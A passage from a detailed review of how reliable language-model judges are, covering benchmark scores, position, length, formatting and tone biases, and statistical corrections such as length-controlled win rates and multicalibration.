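| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 (5) | 66.4% | 0.283 (20) |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 (7) | 81.2% | 0.606 (9) |
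| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 0.451 (8) | 66.7% | 0.309 (18) |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 (17) | 86.8% | 0.715 (5) |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 80.3% | 0.392 (20) | 65.6% | 0.271 (21) |

Llama 3.3 70B drops from 5th on MT-Bench to 20th on JudgeBench, while MiniMax M2.7 rises from 17th to 5th. Their kappas on MT-Bench differ by only 0.035, so their order could easily be chance, but their difference of 20 percentage points on JudgeBench is far too large to be chance. Across all 21 judges, the rank correlation between MT-Bench and JudgeBench is about 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Between JudgeBench and RewardBench it is about 0.9.

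MT-Bench scores also don't reflect most of the progress between model generations. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, while on MT-Bench it stayed between 0.45 and 0.46. A judge's agreement with human voters is therefore a poor guide to whether it can recognise a correct answer in mathematics or code.

The study probably underestimates the accuracy of some judges. To make the models comparable, Norman and colleagues switched off or limited the hidden reasoning that many of them do before answering. GPT-5.4 scored 81.2% with reasoning off. They list no such restriction for GPT-oss 120B and MiniMax M2.7, which both ranked much higher on JudgeBench than on MT-Bench. The reasoning settings may therefore explain part of the difference between the two rankings.

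### Why the 2024 and 2026 figures aren't directly comparable

The best judges' scores of 81% and, little over a year later, 96% aren't directly comparable. Tan and colleagues required a correct verdict in both orders, while the exact-match figures from 2026 come from one judgment per pair. The two rules give similar results only for a judge whose verdicts don't depend on the order.

A judge's accuracy under the stricter rule is its average accuracy minus half its flip rate, because a judge whose verdict changes with the order is right once and wrong once. GPT-4o-mini scored 67.6% in the 2026 study with a flip rate of 38%, which gives about 49% under the stricter rule, close to the 50.0% it scored in 2024. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a flip rate of only 2%, so its score would fall by about one point. The change of rule therefore raises weak judges' scores substantially and hardly affects those of the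 strongest.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested seven judges on the same 350 pairs in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* and required a correct verdict in both orders, which allows a better comparison over time. GPT-4o scored 51.1%, almost the same as its 2024 result with the plain prompt. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68.3%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 81.6% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 86.8%. So judges have improved a lot since GPT-4o, even under the stricter rule.

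Other details of the set-up also affect JudgeBench scores, so a score means little unless it is reported with the scoring rule, the set of pairs and the reasoning setting. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better in this study than in the one by Norman and colleagues (83.8%), despite the stricter rule, probably because Norman and colleagues limited its hidden reasoning to 128 tokens. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) had judges give scores from 1 to 10 and used all 620 pairs, including those written by Claude. In that study, GPT-oss 120B favoured the correct response in 75.8% of pairs, compared with 85.4% in the study by Norman and colleagues, while Qwen3.5-35B, a fairly small open model, reached 87.4%. *RTLC* (2026) uses another rule, plain accuracy with any output other than A or B counted as wrong.

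### Does exact match overstate judges' ability?

Norman and colleagues warn that exact match overstates judges' ability, because on MT-Bench it is 34 to 41 percentage points higher than kappa. They attribute the gap to chance agreement and equate an exact match of 80% to 85% with a kappa near 0.48. But with three equally common labels, chance agreement would account for less than eight points of the gap at an exact match of 85%.

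The rest of the gap arises because kappa includes the pairs that the human labelled a tie, which exact match leaves out. Gemini 3.1 Pro's kappa of 0.511, with chance agreement of one third, implies that it matched the human label on 67% of all pairs. If a third of those labels were ties, Gemini's 85% accuracy on the other pairs would contribute 57 of the 67 points, and it would have matched only about a third of the human ties. Most of the gap therefore comes from disagreement between judges and people about whether two responses are equally good, so the lower kappa doesn't mean that the 85% accuracy was mostly luck.

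JudgeBench has no ties among its labels. When two labels are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa equals twice the exact match minus one. Claude Haiku 4.5 has an exact match of 83.1% and a kappa of 0.653, close to the 0.662 the formula gives. Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 96.4% should give a kappa of 0.93, but the study reports 0.84. Opus 4.6 has a lower exact match than Gemini but a higher kappa, which shouldn't happen if both figures cover the same pairs.

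The most likely explanation is that the exact-match figures leave out pairs on which the judge declared a tie or gave no readable verdict. If so, the kappa values imply that Gemini was right on about 92% of all 350 pairs and Opus on about 94%. Both scores are still very high, but they rank Opus above Gemini, the reverse of the exact-match order.

### Harder tests

As scores rose, researchers built harder benchmarks, mostly by changing the number of responses, the type of task or the kind of error.

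*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a judge or reward model can pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Most of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so models are less likely to have seen them in training. For the 183 mathematics questions, the researchers used majority voting among sampled answers to find candidates and then checked every item by hand. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the correct response 89.8% of the time, Claude Opus 4 74.9%, and the reward model with the best overall score 77.6%.

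Leading models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench, but some of the drop comes from the format, which requires a judge to prefer the correct response to three others instead of one. A judge that gets each comparison right 95% of the time, independently, picks the correct response out of four 86% of the time. By the same calculation, Gemini's score of 89.8% corresponds to about 96.5% on single pairs.

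*CodeJudgeBench* (2025) covers three coding tasks: writing a program, repairing one and writing tests for one. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet did best, while several judges that don't reason before answering, including Claude 3.5, scored below 60%. Judges were least accurate when comparing tests and most accurate when comparing repairs, perhaps because a repair task includes the faulty code and its error message. Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, beat a 70-billion-parameter judge trained specifically for judging. In the study by Norman and colleagues, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning turned off had the lowest exact match on JudgeBench of all 21 judges.

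Li and colleagues varied the kind of error. They took questions with known answers and had GPT-4o write a short explanation of each answer, then a second version with one planted error. On the full set, most judges were right more than 90% of the time on most measures. On 139 pairs with subtler flaws, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 76.3% of the time. It found invented facts in 80.8% of cases, but when one answer left out an important qualification, it preferred the complete answer in only 36.7%. The last figure comes from 30 pairs, and an answer without its qualification isn't always false, so some of these verdicts are more defensible than preferring an answer with an arithmetic error.

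The lowest scores come from JudgeBench-Pro, which Lai, Ou and colleagues (2026) introduced in *BiasScope* and built from the 620 original pairs. They had a language model rewrite each incorrect response in ten ways that exploit known weaknesses of judges, such as favoring novel information, while trying to keep the wrong answer. They kept a rewritten pair only if another model, Qwen3-32B, chose the wrong response in both orders. Checking these pairs by hand left 1,178. GPT-4o was wrong on 74.7% of them, and Doubao-Seed-1.6, the best of five judges, on 20.4%.

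The researchers selected pairs that one judge had already got wrong twice, so a judge with similar weaknesses will fail on most of them. GPT-4o's 75% error rate therefore doesn't mean that it is usually wrong when a response is attractively written. The benchmark is more useful for comparing judges. When Li and colleagues required correct verdicts in both orders, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 86.8% on JudgeBench to 71.4% on JudgeBench-Pro. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 66.4% to 15.6%, a far larger drop than its JudgeBench score would suggest.

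### Close to the ceiling

A score of 95% on JudgeBench leaves about 17 wrong verdicts, and some of those may be counted as wrong because of errors in the labels. When Lai and colleagues had GPT-oss 120B compare the final answers in 610 of the original pairs, it found that both responses gave the same answer in 40 of them (6.6%). If that is correct, those pairs have no right choice, and a judge that guessed on them and got every other pair right would score about 97%.

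In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), human reviewers re-examined 15 JudgeBench pairs on which two strong judges, one of them GPT-6, both disagreed with the label. The label was clearly right in only four pairs, and the judges were right in one. In the other ten, the reviewers couldn't pick one response as better, often because both were acceptable. These were the most suspicious pairs, so they are weak evidence about the other labels. But because of doubtful labels like these, the last few points on the benchmark can't be used to rank judges. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces some such errors to wrong entries in MMLU-Pro's answer key, which reappear in benchmarks built from it. MMLU-Pro supplied 154 of JudgeBench's 350 pairs.

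Even with perfect labels, a high score would show only that current judges can handle questions on which GPT-4o was unreliable in 2024. The questions come from public collections, so some models may have seen them in training. Because the two responses in each pair come from the same model and are usually similar in length, the benchmark barely tests how a judge responds when the wrong answer is much longer or more polished.

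An up-to-date version of the test would have to use a current model's mistakes. The procedure works with any model and any set of checkable questions, so researchers could have one of today's strongest models attempt harder problems and pair its right and wrong answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell by almost 20 points when Tan and colleagues built the pairs from its own responses, and a judge that scores 95% on pairs built from GPT-4o's responses could also score much lower on the new pairs.

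## Controlled experiments on length and formatting

JudgeBench does not show how a judge responds when the wrong answer is much longer than the right one. Researchers have studied the effect of length in two ways. Some correlate a judge's verdicts on existing pairs with the difference in length. Others use controlled rewrites, in which they lengthen a response or change its layout while trying to keep its content fixed, and see how the judge reacts.

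### What each method can show

An evaluator can calculate the correlation between response length and a judge's preference from verdicts it already has. But longer responses are sometimes better, and a good judge will then favour them. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues split a judge's preference into two parts. "Desirability" covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in a response, which does depend on length. A positive correlation may therefore mean that the judge rewards padding, or that the longer responses contained more information.

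A correlation of zero is just as hard to interpret. Suppose the longer response is correct in 40 of 100 pairs. A perfect judge picks the longer response 40 times. A judge that also picks it in ten of the other 60 pairs because of its length picks it 50 times, so it shows no overall preference for longer responses despite getting those ten pairs wrong. If the pairs have trustworthy labels, the bias is easy to detect, because this judge is right every time when the correct response is longer and 83% of the time when it is shorter.

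Comparing a text with a controlled rewrite of it avoids this difficulty. But a language model usually does the rewriting, and it may add a helpful explanation, drop a necessary one or introduce a mistake.

Most rewrites also compare two equally correct versions of an answer. The evidence from checking, *c*, is then zero in the earlier log-odds formula, so even a very small presentation effect, *s*, can decide the verdict. A judge that always prefers the neater of two correct answers might therefore never prefer a neat wrong answer to a plain correct one.

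### Has length bias faded?

Norman and colleagues calculated the correlation between length difference and verdict for their 21 judges on MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. The correlation was highest for GPT-4o-mini, at 0.0103, and below 0.005 for 17 judges. They contrast this with work from 2023 in which length and style explained 20% to 40% of the variance, and recommend that evaluators stop emphasizing length bias under standard pairwise prompts. They used a single prompt, with built-in reasoning switched off or limited, and don't consider the problem solved in general.

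These figures are weak evidence of a decline. GPT-4o, from May 2024, has a correlation of 0.0031, and Claude Opus 4.6, released almost two years later, is no better at 0.0032. The values are also smaller than expected from chance. If length were unrelated to the verdicts, a correlation over 2,391 pairs would typically be about 0.02 from zero, but these average 0.003. This is less surprising because the 21 judges read the same pairs, but it is still odd.

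The calculation may be responsible. Norman and colleagues don't explain how they combined the verdicts from the two orders. If they recorded which side won but didn't reverse the length difference after swapping the answers, every pair of consistent verdicts would cancel out, and any judge with stable verdicts would score close to zero. Their raw data would be enough to check this.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five of the same judges with controlled rewrites between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short response to each of 50 questions, averaging 64 words, and an expanded version, averaging 178 words, that was supposed to add elaboration but no new facts. Judges could declare a tie, which an unbiased judge should have done every time. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter one, so it runs from −1 to +1. A second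 set of 50 pairs presented the same content in markdown and in plain prose. The table shows Soumik's scores beside the correlations from Norman and colleagues.

| Judge | Correlation with length | Preference for the longer version | Preference for markdown | Preference for markdown, mathematics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 | +0.25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 | +1.00 |
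| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 | +0.95 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 | +0.35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 | +1.00 |

Since the models are the same, progress between model generations can't explain the disagreement. Llama has one of the lowest correlations and the strongest preference for padding. With only 50 pairs, chance can easily move a length score by 0.2, so GPT-4o and Claude show no clear preference either way, and the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash is borderline. The scores for Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro are too large to dismiss as chance.

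The rewriting also made the "expanded" version shorter than the original in 16 of the 50 pairs. The original analysis scored verdicts by display position instead of actual length, and the paper still contains a sentence saying that all five judges preferred brevity. Rescoring by actual length reversed that finding for three of them.

Soumik also cut 25 comprehensive answers to about 40% of their length and found that the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A judge that always chose the longer text would score 100% on this test, so the result is weak evidence about Llama and the two Gemini models. It is more informative about Claude and GPT-4o, which did not favour filler but still preferred the complete answers.

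In *Auditing the Judge*, Koo, Jung and colleagues (2026) looked for features that characterise the cases where judges and people disagree. They then took pairs on which the judge and people had agreed, edited the responses to change one feature, and counted how often the verdict changed. EconoTimes' *GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* reports that GPT-4o changed its verdict in 39.4% of cases after the researchers recast answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% of a separate set after they altered the length. The mean reversal rate was 28.6% for list formatting, 19.6% for a focus on implementation, 15.4% for a professional tone, 8.3% for technical jargon and 7.9% for narrative structure. These five rates average 16%, although the article's subheading gives 28.6% as the mean across all five features.

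GPT-4o's near-zero correlation, padding score of −0.04 and reversal rate of 36.6% can all be accurate, because the padding score is a net figure. If longer versions gained 18 verdicts in 100 and lost 18 others, the reversal rate would be 36% and the net preference zero. Any rewrite would also reverse some verdicts, because new wording can change what a response conveys, and people's preferences in chat datasets often rest on small differences. EconoTimes gives no reversal rate for a neutral paraphrase and doesn't say whether the edits made the answers longer or shorter. The 36.6% therefore shows that GPT-4o's verdicts are fragile, but it doesn't measure how often GPT-4o picks an answer because it is longer.

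Stronger judges seem less easily swayed. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, added a fixed, innocuous padding string to responses in LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs in which the worse response often looks more attractive. Their measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax judges. This padding can't improve an answer, so the test separates length from quality, but a judge that ignores an irrelevant sentence may still reward a plausible elaboration. The experiment by Xu and colleagues described earlier used elaboration written for each answer and found a similar trend.

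The rewrites therefore support a narrower claim than the correlations do. Length bias is weak in some recent judges and strong in others, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scores well on JudgeBench. A judge's general ability doesn't reliably predict its length bias. The prompt also matters, since GPT-4o's padding score rose from −0.04 to +0.26 when Soumik asked it to reason step by step. *Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that Google's guidance still lists a preference for longer answers and undue weight on formatting among the faults to audit.

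### Layout

Four of Soumik's five judges reacted more strongly to markdown than to length, while Llama reacted about equally to both. Soumik showed each markdown pair in both orders, so position bias can't explain the scores. The preference for markdown was strongest on technical questions. In mathematics, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 chose the markdown version in all 20 verdicts, while in creative writing their scores were +0.25 and 0.00, respectively.

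One could defend that pattern, since numbered steps make a calculation easier to follow. To see whether people shared the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each read 30 of the pairs, in random order and with the markdown version randomly placed first or second. Soumik already knew that the judges tended to favour markdown. The two readers picked markdown 57% of the time. On the same pairs, four of the judges picked it 73% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was close to the human rate at 53%. But the readers agreed on only 53% of the pairs, and the 57% covers all topics together, so it doesn't establish what a mathematician would prefer to read.

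The markdown test also cannot show whether a judge puts style before correctness, since both versions contain the same answer. A judge's formatting preference does practical harm when an evaluator compares two models that are about equally accurate but format their answers differently, because the ranking then depends on layout.

### Reasoning questions

Most of this evidence comes from open-ended conversation. Only 20 of MT-Bench's 80 questions concern mathematics or reasoning, and the correlations cover all 80 together. *Auditing the Judge* drew its cases from five public preference datasets, where the better response is the one people preferred. LLMBar tests whether a response follows its instruction. Soumik's set has ten mathematics and ten coding questions, too few to measure length bias on them separately. The two versions of each response in that set are also meant to be equally correct.

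Two experiments described earlier come closer to comparing a right answer with a wrong one, but neither isolates the effect of length on reasoning questions. Xu and colleagues mainly tested fact-checking, and Lai and colleagues' rewrites for JudgeBench-Pro changed much more than length.

A direct test would start from pairs with one correct and one incorrect solution. The researcher would pad or reformat only the incorrect solution, confirm that its steps and answer had not changed, and compare the judge's accuracy before and after, showing each pair in both orders. Padding the correct solution instead would show whether the judge responds to length in general or gets confused by longer texts. None of the studies above reports such a test for current judges with their reasoning switched on. The strong results on JudgeBench suggest that *c* is now large for such judges on problems of that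 difficulty, in which case padding could change few verdicts. The size of the effect is unknown for problems at the edge of their ability.

### Length-controlled win rates

Evaluators can also correct the results afterwards without changing the judge. The best-known correction is the one for AlpacaEval, which compares each model's answers with a baseline's. Developers soon noticed that longer answers won more often. The baseline model, a version of GPT-4, had a win rate of 22.9% against its own ordinary answers when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to be verbose.

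In 2024 Dubois and colleagues introduced length-controlled AlpacaEval, which fits a regression to the verdicts. In slightly simplified notation, the log-odds that the judge prefers model *m* to baseline *b* on prompt *x* are

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m-\theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\!\left(\frac{L_m-L_b}{\sigma}\right) + (\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the difference in general strength between the two models. In the second, *L*<sub>m</sub> and *L*<sub>b</sub> are the lengths of the two answers, σ is the standard deviation of their difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the verdict. The tanh function levels off, so once the difference in length is large, increasing it further has little effect. The last term accounts for prompts that are harder for one model than for the other.

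After fitting the regression, the evaluator sets the length term to zero and averages the predicted probabilities over all prompts. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose a model is as strong as the baseline, φ is 0.8, and its answers are always one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, which gives a raw win rate of 65% and a length-controlled rate of 50%.

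The correction made the benchmark harder to game. The concise and verbose versions of the GPT-4 baseline moved to 41.9% and 51.6%. The rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by visitors' votes, rose from 0.94 to 0.98.

The regression removes any remaining association between length and winning, which is reasonable if length is mostly padding. But suppose a proof needs to cover two cases, and a model writes a longer answer whenever it notices the second one. Its longer answers win because they are complete, and the regression attributes some of those wins to length. Xu and colleagues proved that a more severe version of this problem can't be solved from comparisons alone. AlpacaEval can estimate φ because a model's answers vary in length from prompt to prompt, but calling φ a bias assumes that this variation is unrelated to quality.

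### Style control

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction, called style control, in August 2024. The site ranks models with a Bradley–Terry model, to which its developers added terms for the differences between two responses in length and in the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. The coefficient for length was 0.249, compared with 0.019 to 0.031 for the three markdown features. An increase of one standard deviation in relative length raised a response's odds of winning by about 28%. With style held equal, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose.

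The votes behind this ranking come from people, so human readers also favour length, or qualities that go with it. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which rich formatting and fake references influenced human judges as well as models. Length-controlled AlpacaEval was also evaluated against Chatbot Arena's raw votes. The rise from 0.94 to 0.98 therefore shows that the corrected judge ranks models more as voters do, which isn't the same as ranking them by how often they are right.

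### Multicalibration

*A CaLLM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) generalises these corrections. It starts from a judge that reports its confidence that the first response is better. Such a judge is calibrated if, among the pairs where it reports 70%, people choose the first response 70% of the time. Multicalibration requires this within many groups at once, such as the pairs in which the first response is longer. For a group *g*, the paper defines bias as

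$$\max_{I}\;\bigl|\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,Y-f(X)\mid g(X)=1,\ f(X)\in I\,\right]\bigr|$$

where *f*(*X*) is the judge's confidence, *Y* is 1 if people preferred the first response and 0 otherwise, and *I* is a band of confidence, such as 75% to 85%. If the judge is about 80% confident in a longer first response and people choose it 65% of the time, its bias in that band is 15 points.

The CaLLM method learns to correct a judge's calibration errors from pairs labelled by people. It uses the judge's confidence and embeddings, which are numerical summaries of the two responses, so it can find groups that nobody has named. The main experiment used Muse-Glimmer-30B as the judge and five datasets, the largest with 73,900 pairs. CaLLM reduced the median calibration error associated with length by about 60% compared with the uncorrected judge. None of the existing corrections tested, including a version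 of AlpacaEval's length control, reduced it by more than about 22%. Adding which response was longer as an input to CaLLM lowered the remaining error by another 32% on average.

Accuracy rose as well, by an average of 4.6 percentage points, and the paper proves when this should happen. If *f*\* is the corrected confidence, the gain in accuracy is at least

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,|2f^{*}(X)-1|\cdot\mathbf{1}\{\text{the verdict changes}\}\,\right]-\zeta$$

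where ζ allows for whatever miscalibration remains. With perfect multicalibration ζ is zero. If the correction then changes one verdict in ten and is 60% confident in each new choice, accuracy rises by at least 0.1 × 0.2, or two percentage points.

Accuracy here means agreement with *Y*, the human choice, which on reasoning questions can differ sharply from correctness. For example, a judge might see 100 pairs like the cyclist problem, in which the long response is always wrong. If it gives the long response a 10% chance of being better in each pair, it picks the correct answer every time. If hurried voters chose the long response in 60 of the pairs, the judge has a bias of 50 points against long responses by the definition above. If nothing else distinguishes the pairs, the correction raises the judge's confidence in the long response to 60% and reverses all 100 verdicts. Agreement with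 voters rises from 40% to 60%, exactly the 20-point gain that follows from the theorem, while the number of correct verdicts falls from 100 to zero.

The paper acknowledges that its method inherits the faults of the human labels and doesn't identify what causes a judge's errors. The regression in *Auditing the Judge* also uses human preferences as its standard. It corrected about 31.8% of bias-driven shifts, according to EconoTimes.

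Replacing the votes with labels from an answer key would correct the judge toward right answers, but the correction would still rely on averages. If a judge can't decide between two derivations, a corrected judge can report that the longer one is right in, say, 55% of similar cases. The embeddings are unlikely to add much on hard questions, given that the judge in *CLM-as-a-Judge*, which also compared numerical summaries, did no better than guessing on JudgeBench. Someone or something still has to check the steps to learn which derivation in a particular pair is right.

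## Controlled experiments on confident and persuasive tone

A response can also sound more or less certain without changing its answer. "The average speed is 15 km/h", "I am confident that the average speed is 15 km/h" and "I am not sure, but the average speed is 15 km/h" are equally correct. Linguists call the added phrases epistemic markers. In this section, phrases like "I am confident that" are markers of certainty, and phrases like "I am not sure, but" are markers of doubt.

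### One answer, three levels of certainty

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested the effect of both certainty and doubt. They used 2,000 answers from GPT-4 and New Bing to factual questions, which people had marked right or wrong. GPT-4o added a marker of certainty to one copy of each answer and a marker of doubt to another, and left a third copy unchanged. The markers were the 20 most frequent of each kind in language models' writing. Annotators checked that each answer was still as right or wrong as before, and reworded about 2% of the answers because the marker sounded unnatural.

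In this part of the study, the judge decided whether a single answer matched a reference answer known to be correct. This required no knowledge of the topic, so the marker should have made no difference. The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

| Judge | No marker | Certainty | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 |
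| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 |

All five judges accepted fewer correct answers when the answers expressed doubt. The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favored markers, but the main results seem to have swapped that judge's figures for correct and incorrect answers. The figures above come from the paper's breakdown by question set and follow the general pattern.

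Doubt also made judges reject more wrong answers. GPT-4o rejected 82.1% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 88.6% when they expressed doubt, so it became stricter towards doubtful answers in general. Some of this strictness could be defended, because about a tenth of the markers of doubt were "I cannot provide a definitive answer", which comes close to declining the question. Human judges with the same reference answers, however, were hardly affected by the markers. On a sample of 100, they were 87.3% accurate without markers, 87.3% with certainty and 87.0% with doubt.

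### A right answer against a wrong one

For pairwise judging, Lee and colleagues built a separate set of 823 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect response to an instruction. Many of the tasks are short, such as finding the first prime number above 50. They added markers in every combination and showed each pair in both orders. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that favored the correct response.

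| Judge | Both plain | Correct one doubtful, wrong one plain | Correct one doubtful, wrong one certain | Correct one plain, wrong one certain | Correct one plain, wrong one doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 46.8 | 52.2 | 84.1 | 94.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.3 | 58.0 | 63.4 | 81.7 | 90.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 88.5 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 90.4 | 95.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 92.9 | 86.3 | 88.8 | 93.9 | 94.9 |
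| GPT-4o | 93.3 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 95.1 | 96.2 |

Judges were less likely to pick a response that expressed certainty, and less likely still to pick one that expressed doubt. Every judge picked the wrong response less often when it was worded with certainty than when it was worded plainly. By this measure, the word "definitely" in the wrong cyclist answer would have made judges slightly less likely to pick it. Judges picked a wrong answer far more often when the right one expressed doubt.

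The results fit the earlier log-odds formula quite well. For GPT-4o, the log-odds of a correct verdict are 2.6 when both responses are plain, 2.0 when the correct one is doubtful and 3.2 when the wrong one is doubtful, which gives *c* = 2.6 and *s* = 0.6. For Llama 3 8B, *c* is only 1.2 and *s* is about 1.4, so the stronger judge was both better at checking and less sensitive to tone. If GPT-4o kept the same *s* on a question it couldn't check at all, it would pick a correct but doubtful response only 35% of the time. This is an extrapolation, because most of these pairs were easy for GPT-4o.

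A judge's penalty for expressions of doubt can reverse a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o's answers beat those of GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons. After the researchers added markers of doubt to GPT-4o's answers, those answers won only 22.8%.

They also tried two changes to the prompt, again with Llama 3 70B. When the correct response expressed doubt and the wrong one was plain, warning the judge that the markers may be deceptive raised its accuracy from 72.0% to 74.1%, and asking it to reason step by step raised it to 87.1%. Reasoning also raised its accuracy on plain pairs, from 88.5% to 94.8%. Expressing doubt still lowered the log-odds of the judge choosing the correct response by about 1.0, compared with 1.1 without reasoning, so most of the gain came from better checking. With single answers, reasoning made the problem worse, as the share of GPT-4's correct but doubtful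 answers that the judge accepted fell from 91.8% to 80.0%.

### Assertive and persuasive wording

A text can also sound assertive without mentioning confidence. In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) had a language model write two paraphrases of the same summary, then made one more assertive while trying to keep its facts unchanged. The judges were five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each. Under a plain prompt, the assertive version's share of verdicts rose by 4 to 11 percentage points. It rose by 8 to 14 points when the prompt listed accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency as criteria, so listing criteria doesn't by itself prevent the bias.

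A third prompt nearly removed the effect, with the assertive version's share rising by at most 2 points. Under this prompt, the judge first wrote notes on each criterion with quoted evidence, then scored the summaries from those notes alone. But the judges also declared 82% to 94% of near-equal pairs a tie, compared with almost none under the plain prompt. So many ties left less room for tone to change the verdict, and the experiment had no pairs in which one summary was right and the other wrong.

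These judges favored assertiveness, while those of Lee and colleagues slightly penalized claims of certainty. The two results are compatible, since the more tentative text lost in both experiments. A plain sentence such as "the average speed is 15 km/h" is already a firm assertion, so "I am confident that" only adds a remark about the writer, whereas rewriting a whole summary can remove tentative wording throughout.

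In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive language raised scores for wrong mathematics solutions by up to 8% on average.

### Phrases that imitate reflection

Reasoning models often write words such as "wait" when they go back over a step. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that models trained on such text would treat whatever follows it as the more considered answer. They inserted "wait, wait, wait... let me think about it" between the two responses in pairs from four preference datasets. DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and a smaller model distilled from R1 then favoured the second response more strongly. DeepSeek-V3 isn't a reasoning model, so the researchers suggest the cause may be training data the three models share.

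The phrase wasn't part of either response, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a wrong solution contains a false moment of reflection. The experiment also used only preference pairs, so the nearest evidence on factual questions comes from the same study's tests of two other cues: a false claim that most people favour a wrong answer, and a false expert endorsement of a wrong answer. The factual questions came from MMLU-Pro and had ten options each. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, for DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3.

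| Cue and judge | Preference pairs (average of four sets) | Mathematics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| False majority, DeepSeek-R1 | −20.5 | −10 | +5 |
| False majority, DeepSeek-V3 | −32.5 | −2 | −6 |
| False expert, DeepSeek-R1 | +2.5 | −3 | −13 |
| False expert, DeepSeek-V3 | −0.3 | −27 | −31 |

The false majority misled judges far more on preference pairs, where they had no definite answer to rely on. The false expert had little effect on those pairs, but in mathematics and chemistry it misled DeepSeek-V3 badly and DeepSeek-R1 much less. Small differences in the table are weak evidence, since DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on the unaltered chemistry questions varied between 76% and 95% across experiments.

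Wang and colleagues also tried a prompt that warned the judge about specific biases and another that asked it to review its own reasoning for bias. Against the false majority, the warning raised average accuracy by 19 points on one preference dataset but lowered it by 2 in chemistry, while self-review raised it by 10 points on the preference dataset and 8 in chemistry. Against the false expert, each prompt raised accuracy by 1 or 2 points on the preference dataset and about 15 in chemistry. Wang and colleagues did not test either prompt against the "wait" phrase.

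### Tone and citations with current judges

False claims that most people prefer the worse response sway newer judges much less than they swayed older ones. In October 2026, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* reported tests of five judges from 2026: Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and GPT-6.1 Sol. It counts a cue as a bias if the cue clearly changes more than 5 verdicts in 100 beyond those that change when the judge simply sees the same pair again. By that standard, the false claim biased none of the five judges.

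Emotional tone still affected the judges' choices. The test used 150 mathematics and science questions, each with two responses that reached the correct answer, one clearer than the other. A language model rewrote one response in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The tone affected the 2026 judges at least as strongly as GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, mostly making them less likely to choose the rewritten response. In the tone and padding tests combined, the rate of choosing the clearer response fell from 94% to 77% for GPT-6.1 Sol, from 97% to 84% for Claude Sonnet 5.5, and from 99% to 87% for GPT-4o.

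The rewriting may have made the clearer response less clear, in which case some of the changed verdicts were reasonable. A few rewrites changed almost every judge's verdict while others changed almost none, which suggests that some altered more than the tone. As in the markdown test, both responses were correct, so the result doesn't show whether tone can outweigh correctness.

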